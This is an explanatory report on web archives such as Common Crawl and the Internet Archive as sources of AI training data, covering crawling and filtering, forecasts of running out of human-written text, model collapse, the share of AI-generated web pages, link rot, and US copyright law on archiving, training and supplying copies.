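# Governing web archives as a scarce public resource for AI training

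## What is a web archive, and how does a web page become training data?

A web archive is a collection of dated copies of web pages that an institution keeps so that people can read or analyse them later. Web pages change and disappear, and the archive is often the only place where an old version survives. A program called a crawler visits web pages automatically and copies them. Each stored copy of a web address at a particular moment is called a capture.

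Journalists use web archives to check what a company or a government once had on its site, and Wikipedia relies on them to repair dead links. Since about 2019, many companies and research groups have also used them to build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and one archive, Common Crawl, has supplied a great deal of it.

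### Three kinds of archive

Common Crawl is a small American nonprofit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers and small firms the kind of web data that only the big search companies held, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation. About once a month, it publishes a new crawl, a sample of the web that anyone can download in full for free.

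The crawls are now smaller than Common Crawl's home page suggests. Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month, but Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 2.20 billion pages for the crawl of 6 to 19 November. The notices for October and September 2026 give 2.16 and 2.17 billion. Only 27% to 38% of the addresses in each autumn crawl were new to Common Crawl.

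The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, is older and much larger than Common Crawl. It has saved web pages since 1996 and announced in *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025) that its collection had passed a trillion pages in October 2025. Edwards (2026), who manages its infrastructure, puts the current pace at 800 million pages a day. At that rate, it captures more pages in three days than Common Crawl does in a month. The public can view these pages through the Wayback Machine, a website where a reader enters an address, picks a date and sees the page as it was then.

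National libraries run the third kind of web archive. Many countries require publishers to give the national library a copy of what they publish, and have extended this duty, called legal deposit, to the web. The same laws often allow people to read the archived pages only inside the library.

| Archive | What it collects | How people reach it | Dates and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | A monthly sample of pages from across the web | Free bulk download, open to anyone | Since 2008; over 300 billion pages in all, 2.20 billion in November 2026 |
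| Internet Archive | Pages from across the web, every day | One page at a time through the Wayback Machine, open to anyone | Since 1996; over 1 trillion pages |
| National web archives | Pages connected with one country, under law | Often only on library premises | Differ from country to country |

The third column matters most to model developers, who need billions of pages. The Internet Archive has more pages, but Common Crawl provides its pages in bulk.

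### The path of one article

If a regional newspaper put a news article on its website in the spring of 2019, several things had to happen before a language model could learn from it.

First, Common Crawl had to pick the page. The organisation keeps a database of known web addresses (25 billion in August 2023, according to Baack) and visits only a fraction of them in any month. It ranks each web domain, such as the newspaper's, by harmonic centrality. Roughly, every other domain adds to the newspaper's score according to how many links it takes to get from that domain to the newspaper's. A domain that links directly to it adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on. A domain with a high score is more likely to be crawled, and more of its pages are collected. Addresses that the crawler has never visited, or not for some time, get extra points. So a famous newspaper will have many articles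 in the archive, a little-known one may have a handful or none, and neither will have its complete site there. Common Crawl's chief crawl engineer told Baack that the archive's share of the whole web is "very, very small".

Next, the crawler checks the newspaper's robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Each group of rules names a crawler and then the paths it may or may not visit. Common Crawl's crawler goes by the name CCBot, and Common Crawl tells site owners that two lines will keep it away from everything:

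```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

*RFC 9309*, the technical standard for robots.txt files by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, gives priority to the more specific rule when two conflict. If a site has no robots.txt, the crawler may access any page, but if a server error prevents the crawler from fetching the file, it must assume that the whole site is off limits. The standard also states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Robots.txt is a request that a crawler's operator can ignore, though Common Crawl chooses to obey it.

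Suppose the newspaper had no objection on file in 2019. CCBot then fetches the page, waiting a few seconds between requests to avoid burdening the server, as Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. It takes the HTML, the code that holds the article's text and layout, but usually leaves the photographs. It does not log in to websites, which is why much of social media is missing from the archive, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out.

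The capture goes into a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. According to *The stack*, a guide from Archive-It (the Internet Archive's service for other collecting institutions), the file contains the crawler's request, the server's response, and everything the server sent. Each record has a short header giving its date, type and length, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. One WARC file holds many captures; the November 2026 crawl fills 100,000 files, with about 22,000 pages in each.

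Common Crawl does not alter a WARC file after writing it. So if the newspaper added the two lines above in 2023, they would keep CCBot away from then on, but the 2019 capture would stay in the archive unless the newspaper asked Common Crawl to remove it and Common Crawl did.

Layout code isn't useful for training a model, so the next step is to extract the text. Common Crawl does this itself and publishes the text in separate files, called WET files. In the November crawl, the compressed WET files total 6.03 tebibytes, about 7% as much space as the 87.78 tebibytes of compressed WARC files, which hold the full captures. Some developers go back to the HTML and extract the text with their own tools. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a 2026 paper, uses a collection of this sort and gives its size as 240 trillion tokens from all the crawls before 2023. A token is the unit in which developers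 count text, about three quarters of an English word. The total includes repeats because the crawler returns to many pages repeatedly.

Up to this point nobody has judged whether the article is any good. Common Crawl leaves that to its users on purpose. Its director gave Baack the example of a researcher who wants to measure hate speech, and who therefore needs the hate speech left in. Model developers mostly want it out, along with menus, error messages and spam, and so they filter. Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, lists the usual methods, and the article could fall at any of them:

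- A language filter discards pages in the wrong language. The most popular filtered collections are in English only.
- Keyword lists and simple rules discard pages that contain certain words, or lines that do not end in a punctuation mark. C4, a collection that Google built from a single crawl in 2019, used a list of "bad words" aimed at pornography, which also threw out harmless pages from gay and transgender communities.
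- A classifier, which is a small program trained on text that the developer considers good, scores each page by its likeness to that text. The developer sets the cut-off.
- Deduplication removes copies. If our article was an agency story that forty other newspapers also ran, most of the forty-one versions would go.

The losses can be very large. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI prepared the data for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The company started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl, covering 2016 to 2019, and kept 570 gigabytes, or a little over 1%.

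It is unclear whether so much filtering is wise. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared models trained on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions of the same sample. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better when trained on the unfiltered text. The sample was tiny, at 670 million tokens, and the result may not hold for the largest models. If it does, developers have been discarding useful text, and the unfiltered archive is worth more than the popular extracts from it.

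If the article survives filtering, software cuts it into tokens, about 800 for an article of 600 words. The tokens then go into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions slightly. Those 800 tokens would have made up about two billionths of GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl text. No single article matters much to a model of that kind, which is one reason an article's value is hard to estimate.

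### How much have models relied on Common Crawl?

The best-known figure comes from Baack's study for Mozilla, for which he read the research papers behind 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of the models, or 64%, used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true number may be higher, since some developers disclosed too little for him to tell. Only one of the 47 used Common Crawl's separate crawl of news sites, so news articles came in mostly through the main crawl, mixed with other web pages.

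Habit played a part in this. BigScience, a large international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, included filtered Common Crawl text partly because leaving it out would have made its model hard to compare with earlier ones.

For GPT-3 two figures are in circulation. Baack and Common Crawl both put Common Crawl's share of the model's tokens at more than 80%, while *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives 60%. The paper's own numbers explain the gap:

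| Source of text | Tokens available | Share of tokens available | Share of training mix | Times the model saw the text, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages collected by following links) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

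OpenAI had collected 499 billion tokens, 82% of them from Common Crawl. It trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens and did not sample its sources in proportion to their size. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. About 180 billion of the training tokens, or 60%, came from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's statement that more than 80% of GPT-3's "training tokens" came from its data is therefore wrong, though the higher figure is correct for the text OpenAI had collected. Even if our article passed every filter, the chance that GPT-3 was trained on it was less than one in two.

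GPT-3 is six years old, and Mozilla's count stops in October 2023, although Common Crawl still displays the 64% on its website as a headline figure. There is less evidence on later models, but developers who publish their data still rely heavily on Common Crawl. In *Dolma* (2024), an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI, 2,281 of 3,059 billion tokens came directly from Common Crawl and another 198 billion came through C4, for a total of 81%. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, from January 2026, still describes Common Crawl as a foundation for training most language models.

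Outsiders have no good way to tell how much the leading companies' models depend on Common Crawl. OpenAI did not disclose what it trained GPT-4 on, and Meta did not do so for Llama 2. Baack reports that both cited competition, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI now run their own crawlers. The strongest models may depend on Common Crawl much less than GPT-3 did, but they may still use its older crawls, because a company that started its own crawler in 2023 cannot go back and fetch the web as it was in 2019.

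### Copies and stewards

Copyright matters here because every step on the article's path makes a copy. CCBot copies the page from the newspaper's server, and Common Crawl stores that copy and makes another of the text alone. The developer downloads one of these, then writes a filtered version and a tokenized version. The newspaper or the journalist normally owns the copyright in the article, and copyright is first of all a right to control copying, so each copy needs either permission or a rule that makes permission unnecessary, such as fair use in the United States or the exceptions for text and data mining elsewhere. Baack reports that Common Crawl takes only some pages from each site, and seldom any images, to stay within fair use.

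A web archive also needs a steward, a person or body that looks after it on behalf of others. The steward's job includes deciding which pages to collect, how long to keep them, who may copy them in bulk, whether anyone should pay, and what to do when a publisher wants its pages removed. At present, Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and the national libraries each make these decisions for their own collections. Common Crawl has about 18 staff and gets most of its money from its founder's family foundation.

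## In what sense is human-written web text scarce?

Reading a web page does not use it up, and neither does training a model on it. After OpenAI took text for GPT-3 from Common Crawl, everyone else could still download the same pages. Economists call a good like this non-rival because, unlike with oil or fish, one person's use leaves just as much for the next. Anyone who calls web text scarce therefore has to say what there is too little of.

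People have called human-written web text scarce for four different reasons. Humans have written a finite amount, and developers may want more than that. AI-generated text is mixing with human text online. Website owners are blocking crawlers or charging for access. Old pages disappear. Web archives can help with some of these problems much more than with others.

### The stock of human text

The standard estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they later revised with figures for 2024. Their method is a multiplication:

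tokens on the web = number of pages × bytes of plain text per page × tokens per byte

One estimate of the amount of text on the web starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so these central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Simulations using a range for each value gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that width comes from the page count, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

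Not all of this text is useful. From earlier filtering experiments, the authors judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. But training on the same text several times is worth about as much as having three to five times more of it, though the gains fade with further repetition. These two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

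On the demand side, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 10 trillion becomes 400 trillion in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues weighted this trend equally with a second projection, which slows after 2030 because it depends on how much computing power developers can get. Their median date for exhaustion is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. It comes about a year earlier if developers "overtrain", meaning that they train a small model on more text than is efficient because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

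"Exhaustion" here means that one training run would use the whole effective stock of text. The word is misleading because the text would still exist, and a rival could train on all of it again. Developers would lose only the option of improving a model by adding more human text of the same kind, and they could not easily pay for a new supply. By the paper's arithmetic, 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, roughly what Common Crawl holds, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

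### What has happened since the forecast

The forecast range begins in 2026. The leading companies do not publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell whether any has reached the limit. If the limit were already holding models back, one would expect pretraining to be slowing down, but the newest figures suggest it isn't.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, averaged over all the tokens. A perfect model would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

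Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They left out an internal model that OpenAI also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. This means that perplexity (in effect, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

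I don't think the curve is enough to show that human text isn't scarce, for reasons mostly unrelated to its accuracy.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and code is the kind of text for which developers have the best substitutes for human writing. Raschka also mentions that developers tune the share of code in the training mix, and a model trained on more code will predict code better.

A rival explanation for the timing comes from gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, who points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so two years of delayed research and computing power may have arrived at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. On gw's account, the failure to scale up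 explains those flat years rather than a shortage of text, and the steep fall since then is not evidence that text is abundant.

The measurement is also uncertain, because the test set is small and a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. But a curve that Kaplan published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows that Anthropic's loss has also been falling, so pretraining has not stalled.

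Synthetic training data may be part of the reason. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Synthetic data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check answers and discard the wrong ones. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, was trained entirely on synthetic examples. No program can check an essay or a local news report in the same way.

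Developers have also learned to get more out of the same web. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better collections cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The advantage may be smaller for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. Patel and Han did not test how much synthetic text can add to a collection. They warn that, because "we're not generating more internet", progress will stall if it can't add much.

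The stock of human-written web text is finite, but its useful size depends on technique, as with an ore deposit. This limit has not yet stopped anyone from building a better model. Scarcity is therefore a weaker argument for protecting web archives than the forecasts made it seem.

### Model collapse

Mixing synthetic text with human writing changes what the text is like, which is a separate problem from how much there is. Synthetic text tends to leave out rare things, and these omissions can build up as successive models train on it. It would do later models little harm if it were a faithful sample of what people write.

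Model collapse is the loss of rare features, and eventually of quality, over repeated rounds of training. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, illustrates it with hats. Suppose 1% of people wear red hats and everyone else wears blue. A random sample of 20 people will contain no red hats about 82% of the time. A model trained on such a sample writes only about blue hats. When its output goes online, red hats become rarer there, and the next sample is even more likely to miss them.

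A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, allows an exact calculation. The first curve has variance (spread) σ². Each round draws n samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The next round discards those samples and draws n new ones from the fitted curve.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate comes out too low, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. Each generation applies the factor again, and after k generations the expected variance is

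(1 − 1/n)^k × σ²

With 100 samples and 100 generations, that is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37% of the original variance. This is an average, pulled up by a few runs that keep much more of their variance, and half of all runs end below roughly 13%. The final curve is too narrow, and its centre has typically drifted by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

The effect depends heavily on sample size. With 10,000 samples, expected variance falls by only 1% over 100 generations. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so this mechanism doesn't threaten the common features of English. A dialect or local craft with only fifty pages online is vulnerable because its sample is small.

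Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a real language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Then they had it continue passages from those articles, trained the next copy on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. When each generation was trained only on its predecessor's output, perplexity on genuine Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in the training data for every round, the damage was minor.

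The severe version of the experiment replaces all the old text for each new model, and developers have no reason to do that. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacement to accumulation, where each new model trains on the original human data plus the output of all earlier models.

Their mathematical case is linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, every round adds a fresh error of the same size, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the error from round i enters with a weight of only 1/i, because the new batch is one among i batches. The squared errors then add up to

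1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the first model's error. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, and with models that generate images and molecular structures, showed the same pattern. Replacement made the models steadily worse and accumulation did not.

Accumulation works even though nobody sorts the human data from the synthetic. After 100 rounds, only a hundredth of the pool is human, yet the error stays within the bound. A web archive that contains synthetic text can therefore still be useful for this purpose, as long as it keeps its old captures and continues to make them available. The bound of 1.64 is not a forecast for the web, because the theorem assumes equal batches and a model that trains on the entire pool, which no developer of web-scale models is obliged to do.

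The live web lies somewhere between the two experiments, since new pages join old ones while some old ones vanish. A developer who can crawl only today's web gets whatever mixture is left, but access to an archive would let them combine new pages with old ones that are no longer online.

### How much of the web is synthetic?

Most of the counts sample pages from a web archive, run them through software that detects AI writing, and report the share it flags. The results range from a tenth to three quarters, largely because the researchers counted different things.

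*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives the most careful estimate for the web as a whole. It counts pages with text that AI wrote or edited and corrects for the detector's mistakes. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same detector, Open Pangram, on nearly 500,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, looked only at articles and ran 55,400 of them through three detectors. Two other results are second-hand. Mahasenan (2026), in *35 Percent of the Web is AI generated Now, Stanford-Imperial Study Finds*, describes a study of captures from the Internet Archive, and Gandon (2026) reports figures from the marketing company Ahrefs.

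| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All crawlable pages, August 2026, AI-written or AI-edited | 22.9–24.4% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages sampled, July 2026, strong signs of AI | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Only those published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026, mainly AI-written | 49.9% |
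| Stanford and Imperial, via Mahasenan | New websites, AI-written or AI-assisted, up to mid-2025 | 35% |
| Ahrefs, via Gandon | New pages, April 2025, any AI content | 74.2% |

Pew's two figures differ because most of the web is older than ChatGPT, as The Next Web (2026) points out. The Ahrefs figure is high because it includes pages with any AI text; only 2.5% of its pages were purely AI-written. Based on the 2026 evidence, a third to a half seems a fair estimate of AI's share of new writing in English, with the higher figure applying to articles.

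It is less clear where the share is heading. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite's figure reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has hovered around half since early 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* finds that the share among all pages is growing faster every year. A steady flow of new articles, half of them AI-generated, would raise the share among all pages but not at an increasing rate, so some of the growth must come from other kinds of page or from AI editing. Neither result is close to the forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026, which Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes to a 2022 Europol report.

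Detectors make two kinds of mistake. They flag some human pages, and they miss some synthetic ones. If both error rates are known, one can correct the total:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages, and that it wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 60% of synthetic ones. The true share of synthetic pages is then (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or about 15%. Those error rates are invented, but such corrections may explain part of the gap between Pew's 10% and the other study's estimate of nearly a quarter. Differences in language and in what counts as AI editing probably explain some of the rest.

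The correction works for totals but doesn't help classify a single page. In Pew's sample from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, the detector flagged 1.09% of .com pages and 0.41% of .gov pages, and most of those were presumably false alarms. If an archive the size of Common Crawl (300 billion captures) deleted every flagged page, it could lose up to 3 billion pages of human writing at a false alarm rate of 1%. It would also keep all the synthetic pages that the detector missed.

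Synthetic text is unevenly spread across domains, which can help archivists find human writing. In Pew's 2026 samples, about 10% of .com pages showed signs of AI, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Judging by these detector results, a recent capture from a university or government site is still very likely to be human writing.

### The comparison with low-background steel

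Detectors can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a given page, so the date it was captured is valuable evidence. Burden and colleagues compare text from before 2022 with low-background steel. Steelmaking uses air, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945, fallout in the air contaminated new steel with radioactive material. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for steel made before 1945, some of it from sunken warships.

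A capture dated before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022 proves that its text existed by that date, because the archive recorded when its crawler fetched the page. The date printed on the page is much weaker evidence, since a site's owner can put "2015" on something written yesterday. Burden and colleagues warn that people can easily change date stamps, and this applies to archive files too once other people have handled them. A 2019 capture is more convincing if it comes directly from the institution that made it, or if a second archive holds a matching copy.

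An early capture date does not prove that a person wrote the text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and spammers were generating pages with cruder software long before that. Pew's low figures for 2021 suggest that AI writing was rare then, at least the kind today's detectors recognise. An early date also doesn't show that a page is accurate, or that its author would agree to its use for training. A page written in 2012 but first captured in 2026 may still be entirely human, though it is harder to be sure.

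The analogy with steel is imperfect. Any number of developers can copy the same web capture without using it up, unlike a warship melted down for its steel. A radiation counter can show whether steel is clean, but no tool can reliably show whether a person wrote a text. Fallout has also declined enough since countries stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere that new steel now suits most purposes, while the web shows no sign of a similar recovery.

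Unlike old steel, old text goes out of date. A model trained only on captures from before December 2022 would contain no information about the last four years. Developers therefore also need recent text, synthetic or not. The older captures are most useful as the part of the training mixture whose origin is fairly certain.

### Who can get at the text

Text can be plentiful but hard to access. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), Macpherson, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and Tumadóttir, of Creative Commons, describe two ways in which access is closing. They use "extractive enclosure" for AI companies' efforts to lock up good data, for instance through exclusive licences, and "defensive enclosure" for publishers' responses, including lawsuits, paywalls and a growing number of rules against crawlers. They say that the most valuable content, usually human-made,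 is the most likely to be held back.

This scarcity is real for anyone the barrier shuts out, but people created it and could undo it. It affects companies that crawled early less than newcomers, because those companies still have their copies. Burden and colleagues add that email, messaging and document services hold large private stores of text from before 2022, which no newcomer can now collect. They want the law to give newcomers access to such holdings. Public archives already offer some pre-2022 text, since a start-up can download Common Crawl's 2019 captures on the same terms as Google.

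Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, twice their figure for the indexed web. Training on all of this text would delay running out by only about a year and a half, and they say it would gravely violate users' privacy.

### Pages that vanish

In one literal sense, text runs out when the last copy disappears. The best count comes from Pew's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), which checked whether pages sampled from Common Crawl were still online in October 2023. A quarter of the pages from 2013 to 2023 were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. It also found that 54% of English Wikipedia articles had at least one dead reference link.

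Villalobos and colleagues found estimates of link rot, the rate at which links stop working, ranging from 2% to 16% a year. At those rates, the web would lose between 18% and 83% of its pages over ten years. Pew's figure for 2013 works out to a little under 5% a year, towards the lower end, though the 8% loss among the newest pages suggests that many pages disappear early and the rest last longer.

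The text behind a dead link may still exist. The page may have moved to a new address, another site may have copied it, or an archive may have captured it in time. Pew could count the missing pages only because Common Crawl had a record of them, so its figures leave out pages that no crawler ever found. Pages on small sites are the most likely to be missed because of how Common Crawl chooses what to visit.

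A publisher can let crawlers back in, but nobody can recover a page that disappeared before anyone copied it. If 5% of the remaining pages disappear each year, a library that waits five years to start collecting will miss 23% of today's pages.

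## Does copyright law let an archive collect and share text for AI training?

Copyright covers distributing copies as well as making them. An archive that collects and shares web pages without permission therefore needs an exception for both copying and distribution, and a developer that trains a model on the archive's files needs an exception too.

In the case of the regional newspaper's 2019 article, the archive copies the article, the archive supplies the copy to others, and the developer trains on it. A court could find one of these three acts lawful and another unlawful, and the newspaper might have to sue different parties over different acts. In *Discit ergo est*, Mahari and Longpre similarly separate scraping from training, and note that many developers, especially small ones, leave the scraping to others.

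Most of the lawsuits are about training. Courts have said much less about supplying copies, even though that is what makes Common Crawl useful to developers. Of the three acts, supplying copies also has the weakest legal basis in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

Copyright law applies country by country. Common Crawl is American, so mainly US law governs its own copying, but a developer who downloads its files in Munich makes a copy in Germany. The comparison below assumes an archive and a developer in each country, all handling the same article today.

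### Copying the article in the United States

No American statute gives a private archive a general right to copy the web, so it has to rely on fair use. A court weighs four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a different purpose from the original.
- **Nature of the work.** Copying facts is easier to justify than copying fiction. A published news article does fairly well here.
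- **Amount taken.** The archive takes the article's whole text.
- **Effect on the market.** Courts ask whether the use harms the sales or value of the original.

The archive's best precedents come from book scanning. HathiTrust, a group of university libraries, pooled scans of more than ten million books and let the public search them. A search returned page numbers but no text. In 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that copying entire books to make them searchable was fair use. A search index serves a different purpose from a book, and page numbers are not a substitute for reading it.

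The same court ruled for Google in 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million books and showed readers short snippets around their search terms. Its being a commercial company did not change the result. The court gave weight to the limits Google had set, such as blocking parts of each book so that a reader could not piece the text together.

In *Field v. Google* (2006), a trial court in Nevada considered Google's practice of keeping cached copies of web pages and showing them to users in full. The court held that this was fair use and that the author had given implied permission, because he knew how to tell Google not to keep copies and chose not to. A newspaper that raised no objection in its robots.txt in 2019 is in a similar position. But Google kept its cached copies for only a few weeks, while a web archive intends to keep its copies permanently.

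Under these rulings, an American archive that copies the article for preservation and research has a good case for fair use. The case would be stronger if the archive offered only search. Common Crawl lets anyone get the article's full text, whereas HathiTrust's search engine didn't give users whole books. In 2024, the Second Circuit rejected the Internet Archive's fair use defense for lending out complete scanned books.

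### Training on it in the United States

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in copyright cases about language models. Both decided the training question in the developer's favor, but for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's use of books to train its models "exceedingly transformative". But the company had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library, and Alsup held that later using books for training did not make that library lawful. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

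In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued brought no real evidence that models trained on books could flood the market with competing books. That harm worried him most, and he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Alsup had dismissed the worry about competing books, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

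The judges also differed on how to assess the copies that developers make before training. Meta had used pirated books too, and Chhabria judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, while Alsup treated the library as a separate use. An archive would prefer Chhabria's approach because it could then argue that its copying shares the purpose of the later analysis. Alsup's approach would require it to have a reason for keeping the article that doesn't depend on training. Preservation is such a reason, and an archive that copies from the newspaper's own public site isn't using a pirated source.

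One claim remained after Chhabria's ruling on training. The authors said that Meta had distributed their books by using file-sharing software that can upload pieces of a file to other people while downloading it. A developer can therefore win on training and still face a claim over distributing copies.

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, a start-up called ROSS. ROSS had built a search engine for legal research to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, which places short summaries of points of law, called headnotes, above each court judgment.

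*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit's opinion of 29 September, describes how the headnotes reached ROSS's program. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers based the questions on thousands of headnotes. The trial judge found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of those headnotes had been copied.

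The court called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with the headnotes' owner and used them for much the same purpose. Its program found passages in existing judgments and did not generate new text, so ROSS could not make the argument that succeeded in *Bartz*, that a model learns from old writing to produce new writing.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in other AI cases almost at once. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, gives its view in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use and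 thinks the headnotes should not have had protection. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the headnotes were less creative than most works in the generative AI suits, but that ROSS competed more directly with the owner.

For the newspaper, much depends on what counts as market harm. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) explains that the trial judge in ROSS found that the copying damaged Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences. Counting them is arguably circular, because a developer owes a fee only if training needs permission, which is what the court has to decide. But some publishers now sell such licences, and a developer who can get the text free has less reason to buy one. A court that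 counts lost licence fees for this reason will find it much harder to excuse training on news.

News publishers are still suing AI companies. In 2026, almost 50 media companies with nearly 400 news sites in 33 states sued OpenAI and Microsoft, according to heise online's *ChatGPT and Copilot*. A regional newspaper like the one in this example could easily be among the plaintiffs.

### Supplying the copy in the United States

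An archive may infringe copyright directly by making and distributing copies. It may also be liable for what recipients do with those copies, which is called secondary liability.

The Google Books ruling offers archives an argument against direct liability. Google gave each partner library digital copies of the books that the library had provided for scanning. The court accepted this because the library could have made the same copies itself for a lawful purpose. By the same reasoning, if a developer may copy the article from the newspaper's site for training, it should not matter that Common Crawl made the copy first. But Google's partners already held the books and had committed by contract to lawful use, while Common Crawl offers the article to anyone.

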